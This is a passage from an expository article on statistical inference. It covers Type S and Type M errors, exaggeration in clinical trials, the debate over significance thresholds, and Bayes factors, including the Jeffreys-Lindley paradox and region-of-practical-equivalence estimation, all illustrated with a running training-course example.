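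The proportion of girls among human births is very stable. It varies by less than 0.3 to about 2 percentage points with race, parents' age or season of birth, and even famine shifts it by no more than about 3. Gelman and Carlin expected any true effect of parents' attractiveness to be well under one point, so they tried three values for it.

| True difference (percentage points) | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average exaggeration |
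|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0% | 46% | 77 times |
| 0.3 | 5.1% | 40% | 25 times |
| 1.0 | 6.0% | 19% | 8 times |

If the true difference is 0.1 percentage points, a statistically significant result gives almost no information about whether attractive parents have more daughters or fewer. Measuring such a difference properly would require a sample of at least a million parents.

The usual checks would not have caught this. In a study this small, an estimate must be at least 6.5 points to be significant, and a power calculation based on the observed 8 points would give a reassuring 68%. The problem shows up only when someone compares the estimate with outside knowledge about sex ratios.

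Gelman and Carlin got similar results for a 2013 paper that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. Barack Obama's support had varied by only 7 points among all voters during the 2012 campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as a generous guess at the true difference. Under that assumption, the study had 6% power, a 24% chance that a significant result would have the wrong sign, and an exaggeration ratio of 9.7.

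D is hard to choose. Earlier published estimates are often exaggerated too, and for a new topic there may be none. Gelman and Carlin recommend trying a range of values and comparing them with effects that people already understand. Heavy smoking shortens life by about eight years, so they would not plan a study around an earlier estimate that air pollution caused by a policy in China had shortened lives by 5.5 years. This takes judgement, and a researcher who badly wants a result can choose a convenient D. Bayesians have the same difficulty choosing a prior. Still, ordinary power calculations also need an assumed effect, and researchers have a strong incentive to make it large.

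### Evidence from 23,551 clinical trials

The sex-ratio and menstrual-cycle examples are extreme. For a more typical picture, van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, analysed the main results of 23,551 trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a collection of evidence about medical treatments.

Nobody knows the true effect in any one of these trials, but researchers can estimate how the true effects vary across all of them. Each trial's z-score is its true effect, measured in standard errors, plus random noise with a variance of 1. Subtracting 1 from the variance of the observed z-scores therefore gives the variance of the true effects in these units. Van Zwet and colleagues fitted a mixture of four bell curves to the z-scores and did this subtraction for each curve, which let them calculate each trial's likely power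 and simulate exact repeats.

The trials' median power to detect the treatments' actual effects was only 13%, and 12% of the trials reached 80% power. Many of the trials would have had good power to detect the effects the researchers hoped for.

| p-value of the trial | Median exaggeration | Estimate has the right sign | Exact repeat would be significant with the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.67 | 79% | 15% |
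| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1.74 | 91% | 26% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1.56 | 95% | 37% |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 1.35 | 99% | 58% |
| 0.001 or less | 1.16 | 100% | 86% |

Trials with p-values just above 0.05 exaggerate the effect about as much as trials just below it, and most of them have the right sign. When the p-value is between 0.01 and 0.05, the 95% confidence interval contains the true effect only about 90% of the time.

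If the training course were a typical clinical trial, its p-value of 0.046 would put it in the third row. The true effect would then more likely be around 0.18 than 0.283, and a repeat study would have a 37% chance of being significant, compared with 52% if the first estimate were exactly right.

The table also shows that dropping the threshold would not by itself fix the exaggeration. Estimates with p-values between 0.1 and 0.5 are too large as well, because most true effects in the database are small compared with the noise. Readers need to shrink the estimates, including the non-significant ones.

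The figures are averages over medical trials, and other fields could be better or worse. They are also not adjusted for trials missing from the database. If journals and drug companies withheld many disappointing trials, the real power is probably even lower.

### Schimmack's and Lakens's objections

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack thinks "Type S error" is a new name for an old problem. In *Why Gelman is Wrong About Null Hypothesis Testing* (2025) he argues that significance tests have always tested the sign of an effect, because a two-sided test at 5% amounts to two one-sided tests at 2.5%. One can reject the hypothesis that the effect is zero or negative, and the other can reject the hypothesis that it is zero or positive. Researchers who find a significant gain conclude that the course helps, and they will get the sign of such a claim wrong in at most 2.5% of their tests.

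This is correct, and the limit holds in the sex-ratio example. With a true difference of 0.1 points, only 2.3% of studies would produce a significant result with the wrong sign. But only 5% would produce any significant result, so nearly half of the significant results would have the wrong sign. The earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses had the same gap between errors as a share of all tests and errors as a share of significant results. The 2.5% limit is useful to someone who keeps track of every test, but people who read only the significant results need the Type S rate.

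In *Gelman's Type-S Error* (2026), Schimmack replies that statisticians already have a name for the share of significant results that are false, the false discovery rate, and good methods for estimating it. He also objects to Gelman and Carlin's claim that power analysis is flawed. He says power already means the chance of a significant result with the right sign, so studies with high power produce hardly any significant results with the wrong sign (sign errors). In his view, sign errors matter only when power is extremely low, and he treats that case as hypothetical.

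Schimmack is right that enough power solves the problem of wrong signs. By Gelman and Carlin's calculations, about one significant result in a million has the wrong sign at 80% power, and the problem becomes serious only below about 10%. The curves that van Zwet and colleagues fitted imply that about 40% of the Cochrane trials have power below 10%. But those trials rarely reach significance, so only about 2% of all the significant results in the database have the wrong sign. Schimmack is therefore right to worry less about the sign, at least in medicine.

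The argument about signs doesn't address exaggeration, though. At 50% power, sign errors almost never occur, but significant estimates are still about 1.4 times the true effect on average. Schimmack accepts that selection inflates estimates and recommends reporting every result and running larger studies. Gelman replied briefly to the 2026 post that he saw no errors in his work, only a difference in preferred methods.

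Lakens (2025) makes a similar objection in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*. Lakens, a psychologist who writes about research methods, would teach students about exaggeration with the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that can reach significance. It is 0.277 for the course, so anyone who believes the true effect is 0.2 can see that a significant estimate must be too large. The critical effect size is simpler than an exaggeration ratio and nearly as useful.

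Lakens was also surprised that Gelman recommends a method he seldom uses himself. Gelman had already given his reason for seldom using it in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016). Type S and Type M errors describe what happens when researchers select results by significance, which he tries not to do in his own work.

### Choices made after seeing the data

All these calculations assume that the p-values are valid. In Häggström's grandmother example, the p-value was invalid because the researchers ran 24 tests and headlined the best result. A p-value can also be invalid when researchers run only one test.

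Suppose 25 of the people on the course are men and 25 are women, and the course does nothing. The researchers plot the gains before testing anything, notice that the women seem to have changed more than the men, and think of a good reason for it. They test the women's gains and get p = 0.04. They can honestly report that they ran one test, but they would have tested the men if the men had stood out instead. The probability that the more striking group passes the 5% threshold is therefore 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. With four groups to choose from, it would be 18.5%.

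Researchers' analysis choices can depend on the data even when each choice is sensible and fits the theory. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this problem the garden of forking paths. The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement asked researchers to disclose how many analyses they had run. Gelman replied in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that this isn't enough, because a p-value also depends on what the researchers would have done with data they did not see, such as which people they would have excluded or whether they would have combined groups. Repeatedly checking the results and stopping when they look good causes a similar problem.

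In Gelman's view, switching to confidence intervals or Bayes factors doesn't help if researchers still use them to reject a hypothesis of no effect and then claim support for their favourite theory. Committing to an analysis beforehand does help. Some journals now offer Registered Reports, where they accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Patra and Jha cite a 2021 comparison by Anne Scheel and colleagues, in which 96% of standard psychology articles reported support for their first hypothesis, against 44% of Registered Reports. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for their riskier ideas, which would account for part of this very large gap.

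### The dispute over abandoning significance

In *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2019), Gelman, Blake McShane and three colleagues proposed that researchers keep p-values but report them as continuous numbers, without any threshold. They wanted p-values to have no priority over other considerations such as earlier evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism, the quality of the data, and real costs and benefits. They thought a stricter threshold such as 0.005 would have the same faults. The same year, Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and McShane called in *Nature* for scientists to retire statistical significance, and more than 800 researchers signed in support.

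An editorial in *The American Statistician* went further and advised people to stop using the words "statistically significant". It introduced a special issue of 43 papers, though by Mayo's count only five or six of them endorsed the advice. The association's president then appointed the task force that defended properly used tests in 2021. Its members thought thresholds can help when people have to act, provided researchers choose them to suit the study's aims and the consequences of a mistake.

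Following Neyman and Pearson, Lakens defends thresholds because scientists build on one another's claims and a threshold chosen in advance limits false positives. In 2018, he and many colleagues responded to the proposal to lower the default threshold to 0.005 by asking researchers to choose and justify an alpha for each study. On this view, the exact p-value hardly matters. Schimmack says that for a claim from one study, it is important that p is below alpha, but not that it is 0.0002.

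Mayo doubts that anyone can do without thresholds. If chance alone would produce an effect bigger than the observed one more than half the time, she says, nobody should call the result good evidence of a real effect, and anyone who agrees has accepted a threshold of 50%. Even calling a result "inconclusive" seems to her to need a cutoff. Gelman answers that researchers can report estimates, standard errors and intervals, and treat inconclusive results as a reason for more research.

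Mayo's example shows that some results are too weak to support a claim, but not that everyone needs the same threshold or that journals should use it to decide what to publish. Selecting papers this way causes most of the exaggeration. Lakens's guarantee is useful only if researchers fix their analyses in advance and report all of them, and they can easily fail to do this without noticing, as the forking paths show.

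The journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned significance tests and confidence intervals in 2015. Ronald Fricker and colleagues examined the 31 articles it published in 2016 and found several whose conclusions went beyond what the data would have supported if the authors had considered statistical significance. Readers usually couldn't tell, because the articles left out the information they needed. This is one small journal in one year, and its ban was much harsher than McShane and Gelman's proposal, which keeps intervals and p-values. But it is a good reason to think that removing the test doesn't by itself make authors more careful.

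Outside that journal, little has changed. Patra and Jha report that Choi and colleagues (2026) searched biomedical papers from 1990 to 2025. Among papers that give p-values, the share with at least one at or below 0.05 has stayed between 94% and 98% since 1998. This doesn't mean that 94% of tests are significant, because a paper with many p-values is more likely to include a small one. Even so, seven independent tests of true null hypotheses would produce at least one significant result only about 30% of the time. Selection around the threshold is also visible in the published literature, where p-values just below 0.05 are more common than p-values just above it. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* describes this pattern as well known.

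### Deciding without a threshold

A company still has to decide whether to buy the course. McShane, Gelman and their colleagues recommend making such decisions by weighing costs and benefits, allowing for the uncertainty in the estimate. Lakens replied that any yes-or-no decision must have a critical value, which he could convert into a p-value. If so, the proposal would still use a p-value threshold implicitly.

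Gelman answered with an example in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing* (2024). A company is deciding whether to adopt an innovation that costs $10,000. Before testing it, the company describes its belief about the benefit with a normal distribution that has mean zero and standard deviation $100,000. It then runs an experiment that estimates the benefit with standard error s.

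The company's best guess after the experiment is the estimate multiplied by 100,000² / (100,000² + s²). This pulls a noisy estimate strongly towards zero and barely changes a precise one. Adopting the innovation pays, on average, if the best guess is above $10,000, which means that the estimate has to be above

10,000 × (1 + (s / 100,000)²)

Here is that rule for three experiments of different precision, with each cutoff also expressed as a z-score and a two-sided p-value:

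| Standard error | Adopt if the estimate is above | z-score at the cutoff | p-value at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10,001 | 10.0 | far below 0.001 |
| $10,000 | $10,100 | 1.01 | 0.31 |
| $100,000 | $20,000 | 0.20 | 0.84 |

No single significance threshold gives the company's rule. Lakens is right that each row has a cutoff that he can turn into a p-value, but the p-value is different in every row, although the costs and prior beliefs are the same. An estimate of $5,000 with a standard error of $1,000 is five standard errors above zero, yet adopting the innovation would lose about $5,000. An estimate of $25,000 with a standard error of $100,000 is nowhere near significant, but the company should adopt because the best guess is a benefit of $12,500.

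Gelman also worked out assumptions under which Lakens would be correct. If the company cares only about correctly judging whether the benefit is above or below zero, not about how much it gains or loses, and starts with no view about the size of the benefit, its best rule is a fixed p-value cutoff. Under these assumptions, the usual 5% threshold suits a company that thinks adopting a useless innovation is 39 times as bad as rejecting a useful one. Gelman objects that this treats a gain of a billion dollars as no better than a gain of 50 cents.

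This settles the matter for business and policy decisions, where people can put at least rough numbers on costs and benefits. Gelman suspects that Lakens was thinking of a different decision, whether scientists should accept or reject a hypothesis, which Gelman considers unnecessary. He admits that significance tests have some advantages. They are widely known, which makes results easy to compare, and they give researchers far fewer settings to get wrong or manipulate than Bayesian decision analysis does.

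The experimental psychologist Zachary Horne asked Gelman how scientists who give up hypothesis testing should write up their results. Gelman's advice, in *How to discuss your research findings without getting into “hypothesis testing”?*, was to build a model and estimate the quantities in it. For example, he and his colleagues estimated how large an advantage members of Congress gain from already holding office, and how it varied over time and between districts, rather than trying to prove that the advantage exists. Horne said that when he reported estimates, journal reviewers responded with something like "so is your hypothesis right or not?" Another reader complained that a psychologist with a small experiment has no districts or decades to compare, and that "just model it" is little help to someone who has learned only to compare group averages.

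## Posterior probabilities and Bayes factors

A Bayesian test of the training course puts the probability of a zero effect at 37%, 50% or 80%, depending on the prior. Each figure combines the probability the researchers gave a zero effect beforehand with the Bayes factor, which measures how much the data should change their minds.

### Averaging the likelihood

If both hypotheses are simple, the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio, like the 47.5 in the medical test. But "the course has some effect" is composite, so a Bayesian supplies a prior for the effect size, works out the likelihood of the data at each size, and averages these likelihoods, with more weight on the sizes that the prior makes more probable. Then

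BF01 = (likelihood of the data under the null) / (average likelihood under the alternative)

A BF01 of 5 means that the data are five times as probable under the null hypothesis as under the alternative, and a BF01 of 0.2 means that they are five times as probable under the alternative as under the null.

To get from there to a posterior probability, write Bayes's theorem once for the null hypothesis H0 and once for the alternative H1, and divide one by the other. P(D) appears in both and cancels, which leaves

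P(H0 | D) / P(H1 | D) = BF01 × P(H0) / P(H1)

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the Bayes factor. Someone who starts at even odds ends with a probability of BF01 / (1 + BF01) for the null hypothesis.

Because of this averaging, a vaguer alternative can weaken the evidence against the null hypothesis, even if it still includes an effect that fits the data. Suppose the researchers think that if the course works at all, its effect is 0.5. The observed average gain of 0.283 is 0.44 times as probable under no effect as under an effect of 0.5, so BF01 is 0.44. If they instead think 0.5 and 1.0 are equally likely, half their prior is on an effect of 1.0, under which the observed gain would be almost impossible. The average likelihood under the alternative therefore falls by half, and BF01 doubles to 0.88.

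Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, use coin tosses to show how much the Bayes factor depends on the alternative hypothesis. In their example, a coin lands heads on all five tosses. The one-sided p-value for a fair coin is 1/32, or 0.031. If the alternative is a two-headed coin, BF01 is also 1/32, which is strong evidence for the two-headed coin. If the alternative is a tosser whose technique gives heads about 51.5% of the time, BF01 is 1/1.17, which is almost no evidence either way. If the fifth toss had been tails, the p-value would have been 0.19, a mildly surprising result for a fair coin, but the two-headed coin would have been ruled out.

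### The Bayes factor for the course

The usual prior for the course's effect, if it has one, is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ (tau). If the null hypothesis is true, the average gain of n people varies around zero with variance 1/n, because of sampling alone. If the alternative is true, the average varies for two reasons, sampling and the unknown size of the effect, so its variance is τ² + 1/n. The Bayes factor is the height of the first bell curve at the observed average divided by the height of the second. Writing k for nτ², this simplifies to

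BF01 = √(1 + k) × exp(−z²k / (2(1 + k)))

With τ = 0.8 and n = 50, k is 32. At 0.283, the null curve has a height of 0.38 and the alternative curve has a height of 0.46, so BF01 is 0.83. With τ = 1.5, the alternative curve is flatter and its height at 0.283 is only 0.26, so BF01 is 1.47.

| Spread of the prior (τ) | BF01 | Probability of zero effect, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
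| 0.245 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.47 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.91 |

BF01 first falls as the spread grows and then rises. If the spread is tiny, the alternative predicts nearly the same data as the null hypothesis, so the study provides little evidence for either. If the spread is huge, the alternative mostly predicts gains far larger than 0.283. BF01 is lowest at k = z² − 1, where it equals |z| × exp(−(z² − 1)/2). For the course, this minimum is 0.45, at a spread of 0.245.

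If a researcher starts at even odds and uses any prior of this shape, the posterior probability of the null hypothesis is therefore at least 0.31, although the p-value is 0.046. Even this minimum is biased toward the alternative, because the researcher could only be sure of choosing the spread that produces it by looking at the data first.

### Is there an effect, and is it positive?

A Bayesian can also analyse the course without giving zero its own prior probability. If the researchers start with a flat prior, which treats every effect size as equally plausible, the posterior for the effect is a bell curve centred on 0.283 with a standard deviation of 0.141. Since 97.7% of it lies above zero, the course has a roughly 98% probability of helping on this analysis. The other Bayesian analysis, with a spread of 1 and even odds, gave a 50% probability that the course does nothing.

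These figures are consistent. In the analysis with even odds, the posterior probability is about 50% for an effect of exactly zero, 49% for a positive effect and 1% for a negative one. A positive effect is therefore about 40 times as probable as a negative one, which is close to the ratio under the flat prior. But a flat prior, like any other smooth curve, gives every exact value a probability of zero, so researchers who use one have ruled out an effect of exactly zero before collecting any data. Their 98% is the probability that the course helps, assuming it has some effect, whereas the 50% is the probability that it has no effect.

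The p-value is more closely related to the question of direction. The one-sided p-value for the course is 0.023, which is also the probability under the flat prior that the effect is negative. Aust and colleagues trace this match to the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who worked out much of the theory of Bayes factors in the 1930s. Reading a one-sided p-value as the probability of having the direction wrong is a conceptual mistake, but it gives the right number in a simple model with a flat prior.

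### Do p-values exaggerate the evidence?

Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, calculated how low the posterior probability of a point null can be for a given p-value if the null and the alternative start at even odds and the researcher can choose any prior for the effect size within a given family. They did this for several families of priors, from very permissive to fairly realistic.

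| Priors allowed for the effect size | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any at all | 0.128 | 0.035 | 0.0044 |
| Symmetric around zero | 0.227 | 0.068 | 0.0088 |
| Symmetric, with larger effects never more probable than smaller ones | 0.290 | 0.109 | 0.018 |
| Bell curves centred on zero | 0.321 | 0.133 | 0.024 |

Each figure is the lowest possible posterior probability of the null hypothesis, and all of them are well above the p-value. The first row is the most biased against the null hypothesis, because the researcher puts the whole alternative on the exact effect observed. To get the null hypothesis down to 5% at p = 0.05 with a symmetric prior, a researcher would have to give it a prior probability of only 15% and choose the symmetric prior that most favours an effect, which few people would accept as a fair Bayesian test.

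Berger and Sellke attribute the gap between p-values and posterior probabilities to the information a p-value discards. Suppose a Bayesian knew only that the average gain was at least 0.283 in either direction. A large enough effect would make that result nearly certain, so the probability of the null hypothesis could be as low as about 0.044, close to the p-value. But the researchers know that the average was 0.283, at the edge of that range, which is weaker evidence against the null hypothesis.

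Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001) argue the same point from simulated trials, without Bayesian reasoning, in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*. When the null hypothesis is true, 1% of studies give a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05. That share is highest when the true effect is about two standard errors, but it is still only 3.7%. So a p-value just under 0.05 can favour an effect by at most about 3.7 to 1. If the true effect is four standard errors, such a p-value is rarer than under the null hypothesis, because most studies of an effect that large give much smaller p-values.

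Sellke and colleagues also offer a quick conversion. For any p-value below about 0.37,

BF01 is at least −e × p × ln(p)

where e is 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. One way to see where this comes from is to think about p-values themselves. If the null hypothesis is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If it is false, small ones are more common, and a simple family of curves for this has height ξp^(ξ−1), where a smaller ξ means a stronger pile-up near zero. Choosing the ξ that makes the observed p-value most probable gives a height of 1 / (−e × p × ln(p)), and the null hypothesis gives a height of 1.

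At p = 0.05 the bound is 0.41, so the data are at most about 2.5 times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis. If the two hypotheses start at even odds, the null hypothesis still has a probability of at least 0.29. At p = 0.01 the data are at most 8 times as probable under the alternative. For the course the bound is 0.38, a little lower than the 0.45 for bell-curve priors because it covers more kinds of prior. A researcher can calculate the bound from any published p-value without choosing a prior, but it is a best case for the alternative, and the real Bayes factor may favor the alternative much less.

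### The proposal to use 0.005

This arithmetic is the main argument for the 0.005 threshold that Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors proposed in *Nature Human Behaviour* for claims of new discoveries. At p = 0.005, the data are at most about 14 times as probable under the alternative as under the null by the −e p ln p bound, and at most about 26 times under the symmetric prior most favourable to the alternative. These ratios count as substantial to strong evidence on conventional scales. At p = 0.05, the bounds are about 2.5 and 3.4. If one tested effect in eleven is real, a result at 0.05 leaves odds of about 3 to 1 that there is no effect.

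*We should redefine statistical significance*, a summary by some of the co-authors on the Center for Open Science website, says that results with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05 would be called "suggestive" and that readers should treat them as ambiguous. Many of the co-authors would prefer scientists to replace p-values with Bayes factors or other posterior summaries, but Benjamin et al. write that changing the threshold is simple and might catch on quickly.

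The Bayesian argument for a threshold of 0.005 is weaker than it looks, because no fixed p-value corresponds to a fixed amount of evidence. With 50 people and a prior spread of 1, a p-value of 0.005 means the data are about 6.7 times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis. With 5,000 people and the same prior, the same p-value slightly favours the null, with the data about 1.4 times as probable under it (BF01 = 1.4). Berger and Sellke themselves said, in a rejoinder to critics of their 1987 paper, that a p-value needs a different calibration for each sample size and type of problem. The stricter threshold still reduces false positives, which is probably the better reason for adopting it.

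### The lump of probability on zero

All these results assume that the researcher puts a large lump of prior probability, usually one half, on an effect of exactly zero. The same issue of the journal that carried Berger and Sellke's paper also carried a reply to it. Casella and Berger (1987), in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, thought the lump was the problem. (This is Roger Berger. Sellke's co-author is James Berger.)

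Casella and Berger say that most experimenters want to conclude that a new treatment is better, not just that "there is a difference". The natural null hypothesis is then that the effect is zero or negative, and a fair prior gives equal weight to each side of zero without concentrating probability at any single point. Casella and Berger proved that for a wide range of such priors, the lowest possible posterior probability of this null hypothesis equals the one-sided p-value. In some other models it is lower than the p-value, so a p-value can understate the evidence against the null.

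They also proved a result that is awkward for defenders of the lump of prior probability on zero. The null hypothesis here is that the course has a zero or negative effect, and it gets half the prior probability. Because the observed average was positive, the null hypothesis has its highest posterior probability when that whole half is placed on zero, the value closest to the data. So a prior that looks neutral, with half on zero and half on the rest, is the one that favours the null hypothesis most.

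Mayo also takes this side. In her blog post *P-values overstate the evidence against the null* (2016), she says that significance testers are right to object to priors under which a highly significant result can count as no evidence against the null hypothesis, or even as evidence for it.

Berger and Sellke expected the objection. They agree that effects are rarely exactly zero, but say that a point null is a good stand-in for "the effect is too small to matter". Sellke and colleagues give a condition for this. For the course, "too small to matter" has to mean less than σ / (4√n), where σ is the standard deviation of individual gains. That limit is 0.035 standard deviations with 50 people and 0.0035 with 5,000. If the researchers would dismiss any effect under 0.1 standard deviations, the point null is already a poor approximation with 50 people.

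Berger and Sellke defend giving the null hypothesis a prior probability of one-half by asking who would be convinced by a researcher who started it at 10% and then announced that the data had brought it down to 5%. This is a fair point, but a high prior needs defending as much as a low one does. Putting a lump of prior probability on an effect of exactly zero makes sense for telepathy, for homeopathic remedies with no active ingredient left, or for new drugs when most candidates do nothing. It is much less natural for a training course, which will surely change people's test scores a little in one direction or the other, because it gives half the prior to a hypothesis that hardly anyone believes.

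### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

Suppose that 5,000 people take the course instead of 50, that the average gain is 0.028, and that z is 1.96. The p-value is 0.05, so a significance tester would narrowly reject the null hypothesis. If the prior for the average gain under the alternative hypothesis is a bell curve with a spread of 0.707, a scale borrowed from the default in popular Bayesian software, then BF01 is about 7.3. Starting from even odds, the null hypothesis has a probability of 88%.

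The conflict gets worse as studies get larger. Berger and Sellke tabulate it for a prior with a spread of 1 and a p-value fixed at 0.05. The same formula gives the last row here.

| People | Average gain at p = 0.05 | Probability of zero effect, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

With a large enough sample, a result at p = 0.05 can leave the null hypothesis with a posterior probability as close to 1 as desired. The statistician Dennis Lindley published this as a paradox in 1957, although Jeffreys had already pointed it out in 1939. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) compares it to the twin paradox in relativity, a startling result that seems contradictory until it is explained.

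The column of average gains explains this. With 5,000 people, an average of only about 0.028 is two standard errors from zero, which is enough to reach p = 0.05. A prior with a spread of 0.707 puts about 94% of its probability on effects larger than 0.055 in either direction, and 0.055 is the top of the 95% confidence interval. An average as small as 0.028 would therefore be much stranger under that alternative than under the null hypothesis, where it is only somewhat unlikely.

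A BF01 of 7.3 means that the data are 7.3 times as probable under a zero effect as under this particular alternative. It doesn't show that the effect is zero, since the data are also 6.8 times as probable under an effect of 0.028 as under no effect. The p-value doesn't measure whether an effect of 0.028 is large enough to matter. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wijayatunga, 2025) interprets the paradox as a conflict between statistical and practical significance, which arises because researchers use an exact zero to stand in for a small range of acceptable values. This seems right, because a study of 5,000 people can distinguish 0.028 from zero, but the people who commissioned it probably don't care about the difference.

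The paradox is also a problem within Bayesian statistics. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, points out that it is a warning about vague priors. A flat prior can harmlessly represent ignorance in estimation, but it does not work in a Bayes factor, because BF01 grows without limit as the prior's spread grows. For the original 50 people, a spread of 10 gives a BF01 of 9.6 and a spread of 1,000 gives about 957. A researcher who chooses a very wide prior to be open-minded about the size of the effect therefore builds in a preference for the null hypothesis before seeing the data.

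### Lovric's reversal

The table of Bayes factors for the course has values on both sides of 1. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, made this general. In the bell-curve model with a known standard deviation, he proved that for every result with |z| above 1, which includes every significant result, some priors give a BF01 below 1 and others give a BF01 above 1. The two regions meet at a single flip point k*, which satisfies

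(1 + k*) × ln(1 + k*) = z²k*

At k = 0, BF01 is 1. If |z| > 1, BF01 falls as k increases to z² − 1 and then rises without bound, so it equals 1 at exactly one positive k. Setting the formula for BF01 equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives the equation.

Lovric's own example has z = 2.0 and 50 observations, the same numbers as the course. The conclusion flips at k* = 49.4, which is a prior spread of 0.99. An analyst with a spread of 0.8 gets a Bayes factor of 0.83 and concludes that there is an effect, while a colleague with a spread of 1.5 gets 1.47 and concludes that there isn't. The popular default prior is a Cauchy curve, which looks like a bell curve with much fatter tails. With its default scale of 0.707, the Bayes factor for these data is almost exactly 1.00.

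Lovric argues that this seriously damages the claim that Bayes factors objectively measure evidence, and says that frequentists at least agree on the p-value, whatever they think it means. But "reversal" overstates the difference in this example. Starting from even odds, the first analyst ends up with a 45% probability of no effect and the second with 59%, so neither should draw a conclusion. Their Bayes factors fall on opposite sides of 1, but both are weak evidence, and treating 1 as a cutoff is the same mistake as treating 0.05 as one.

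A strong result is also much harder to reverse. With 50 people, the flip point is a spread of 3.2 for z = 2.5 and 12.7 for z = 3. A spread of 12.7 is unreasonable because it treats a course raising scores by 12 standard deviations as plausible. Frequentists don't always agree on the p-value either, because it depends on which other analyses the researchers would have run and when they would have stopped collecting data.

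Lovric's argument is stronger for large samples. For 5,000 people and z = 1.96, BF01 is 0.62 with a prior spread of 0.05, 10.4 with a spread of 1 and 20.7 with a spread of 2, a range of 33 to 1. The Bayes factor starts to favour the null hypothesis at a spread of only 0.09, so it does so under nearly every standard prior. These priors represent different claims and should give different answers. A researcher who chooses a spread of 0.05 thinks that any effect is tiny, while one who chooses a spread of 2 thinks that effects of two standard deviations are unremarkable. But Lovric's result does show that software cannot supply one neutral prior whose Bayes factor measures the evidence in the data without any judgement.

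### Reporting the whole curve

One response is to report the Bayes factor for many priors, as Berger and Sellke suggested in 1987, so that readers can choose their own prior and see how much it matters. *On Bayes factor functions* (Datta, Guha and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a standard method. A Bayes factor function plots the Bayes factor against the effect size on which the alternative hypothesis is centered.

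They recommend a different shape of prior. A bell curve centred on zero is highest at zero, which oddly makes no effect the most plausible value under the alternative hypothesis. Their inverse-moment prior has zero density at zero and peaks at a chosen effect size in each direction. The horizontal axis of the curve is then easy to interpret, because each point on it represents a claim such as "if there is an effect, it is around 0.3".

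Their worked example has 100 observations and z = 1.0, which gives a p-value of 0.32. If the alternative hypothesis is an effect around 0.12, the data are about 2.7 times as probable under the null hypothesis. This ratio rises to about 20 for effects around 0.32 and about 150 for effects around 0.5. So the same study is strong evidence against a medium-sized effect and hardly any evidence against a small one. Reporting only one Bayes factor, or only that the result was "not significant", would have hidden this difference.

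Conclusions drawn from the curve still depend on the prior, because someone has to choose the family of priors and a reader who wants a probability has to pick a point on the curve. But readers can see whether their conclusion would hold under a different choice, and people who disagree about the prior can at least argue about a stated effect size. Reporting the whole curve also helps prevent researchers from trying several priors and reporting only the one they like.

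### Estimating the effect instead

Many Bayesians would start with one smooth prior for the effect, calculate the posterior, and report which effects are probable, rather than test a point null. In *Bayesian Assessment of Null Values Via Parameter Estimation and Model Comparison* (2011), the psychologist John Kruschke compares this approach, estimation, with testing by Bayes factor. He says that the choice depends on the question, but that estimation usually gives richer information.

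The posterior by itself won't say whether the effect is negligible, so Kruschke adds a region of practical equivalence. This is a range around zero that the researchers would treat as no effect for their purposes. For IQ scores he uses 98.5 to 101.5 as an example of what might count as equivalent to the average of 100, which is a tenth of a standard deviation each way. Then the researchers find the interval that contains the 95% most probable effects and compare it with the region:

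- If the whole interval lies outside the region, they reject the null value.
- If the whole interval lies inside the region, they accept it for practical purposes.
- Otherwise they say that they don't know yet.

For the course, the researchers set the region of negligible effects at −0.1 to 0.1. With a flat prior, the 95% interval runs from 0.006 to 0.560. It excludes zero but lies partly inside the region, so they remain undecided. They can add that the effect has about a 9% probability of being negligible and a 90% probability of being a gain of more than 0.1. For the study with 5,000 people, the interval runs from about 0 to 0.055 and lies entirely inside the region, so they accept that the course's effect is negligible. Most people would want the Jeffreys-Lindley problem handled this way.

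Estimation also depends much less than the Bayes factor on the spread of the prior. Spreads of 0.8 and 1.5, which put the Bayes factor on opposite sides of 1, give intervals of 0.001 to 0.547 and 0.004 to 0.556. A prior with a spread of 0.245 is narrow enough to shift the interval to −0.03 to 0.45, because the researchers have assumed beforehand that large effects are unlikely. A vague prior is harmless in estimation, but it can overwhelm the data in a Bayes factor.

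The drawback is that someone has to set the limits of the region. A region of ±0.1 is as much a convention as the 0.05 threshold, unless the researchers can tie it to what the course costs or what a gain is worth. Researchers also can't use estimation to answer a question about zero itself. A physicist who wants to know whether a particle exists, or a psychologist whose theory predicts no effect at all, has a reason to treat zero as a special value, as a Bayes factor does. Kruschke accepts this use, but insists that the prior for the alternative should express a serious theory instead of a default setting.

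### Who wants Bayes factors

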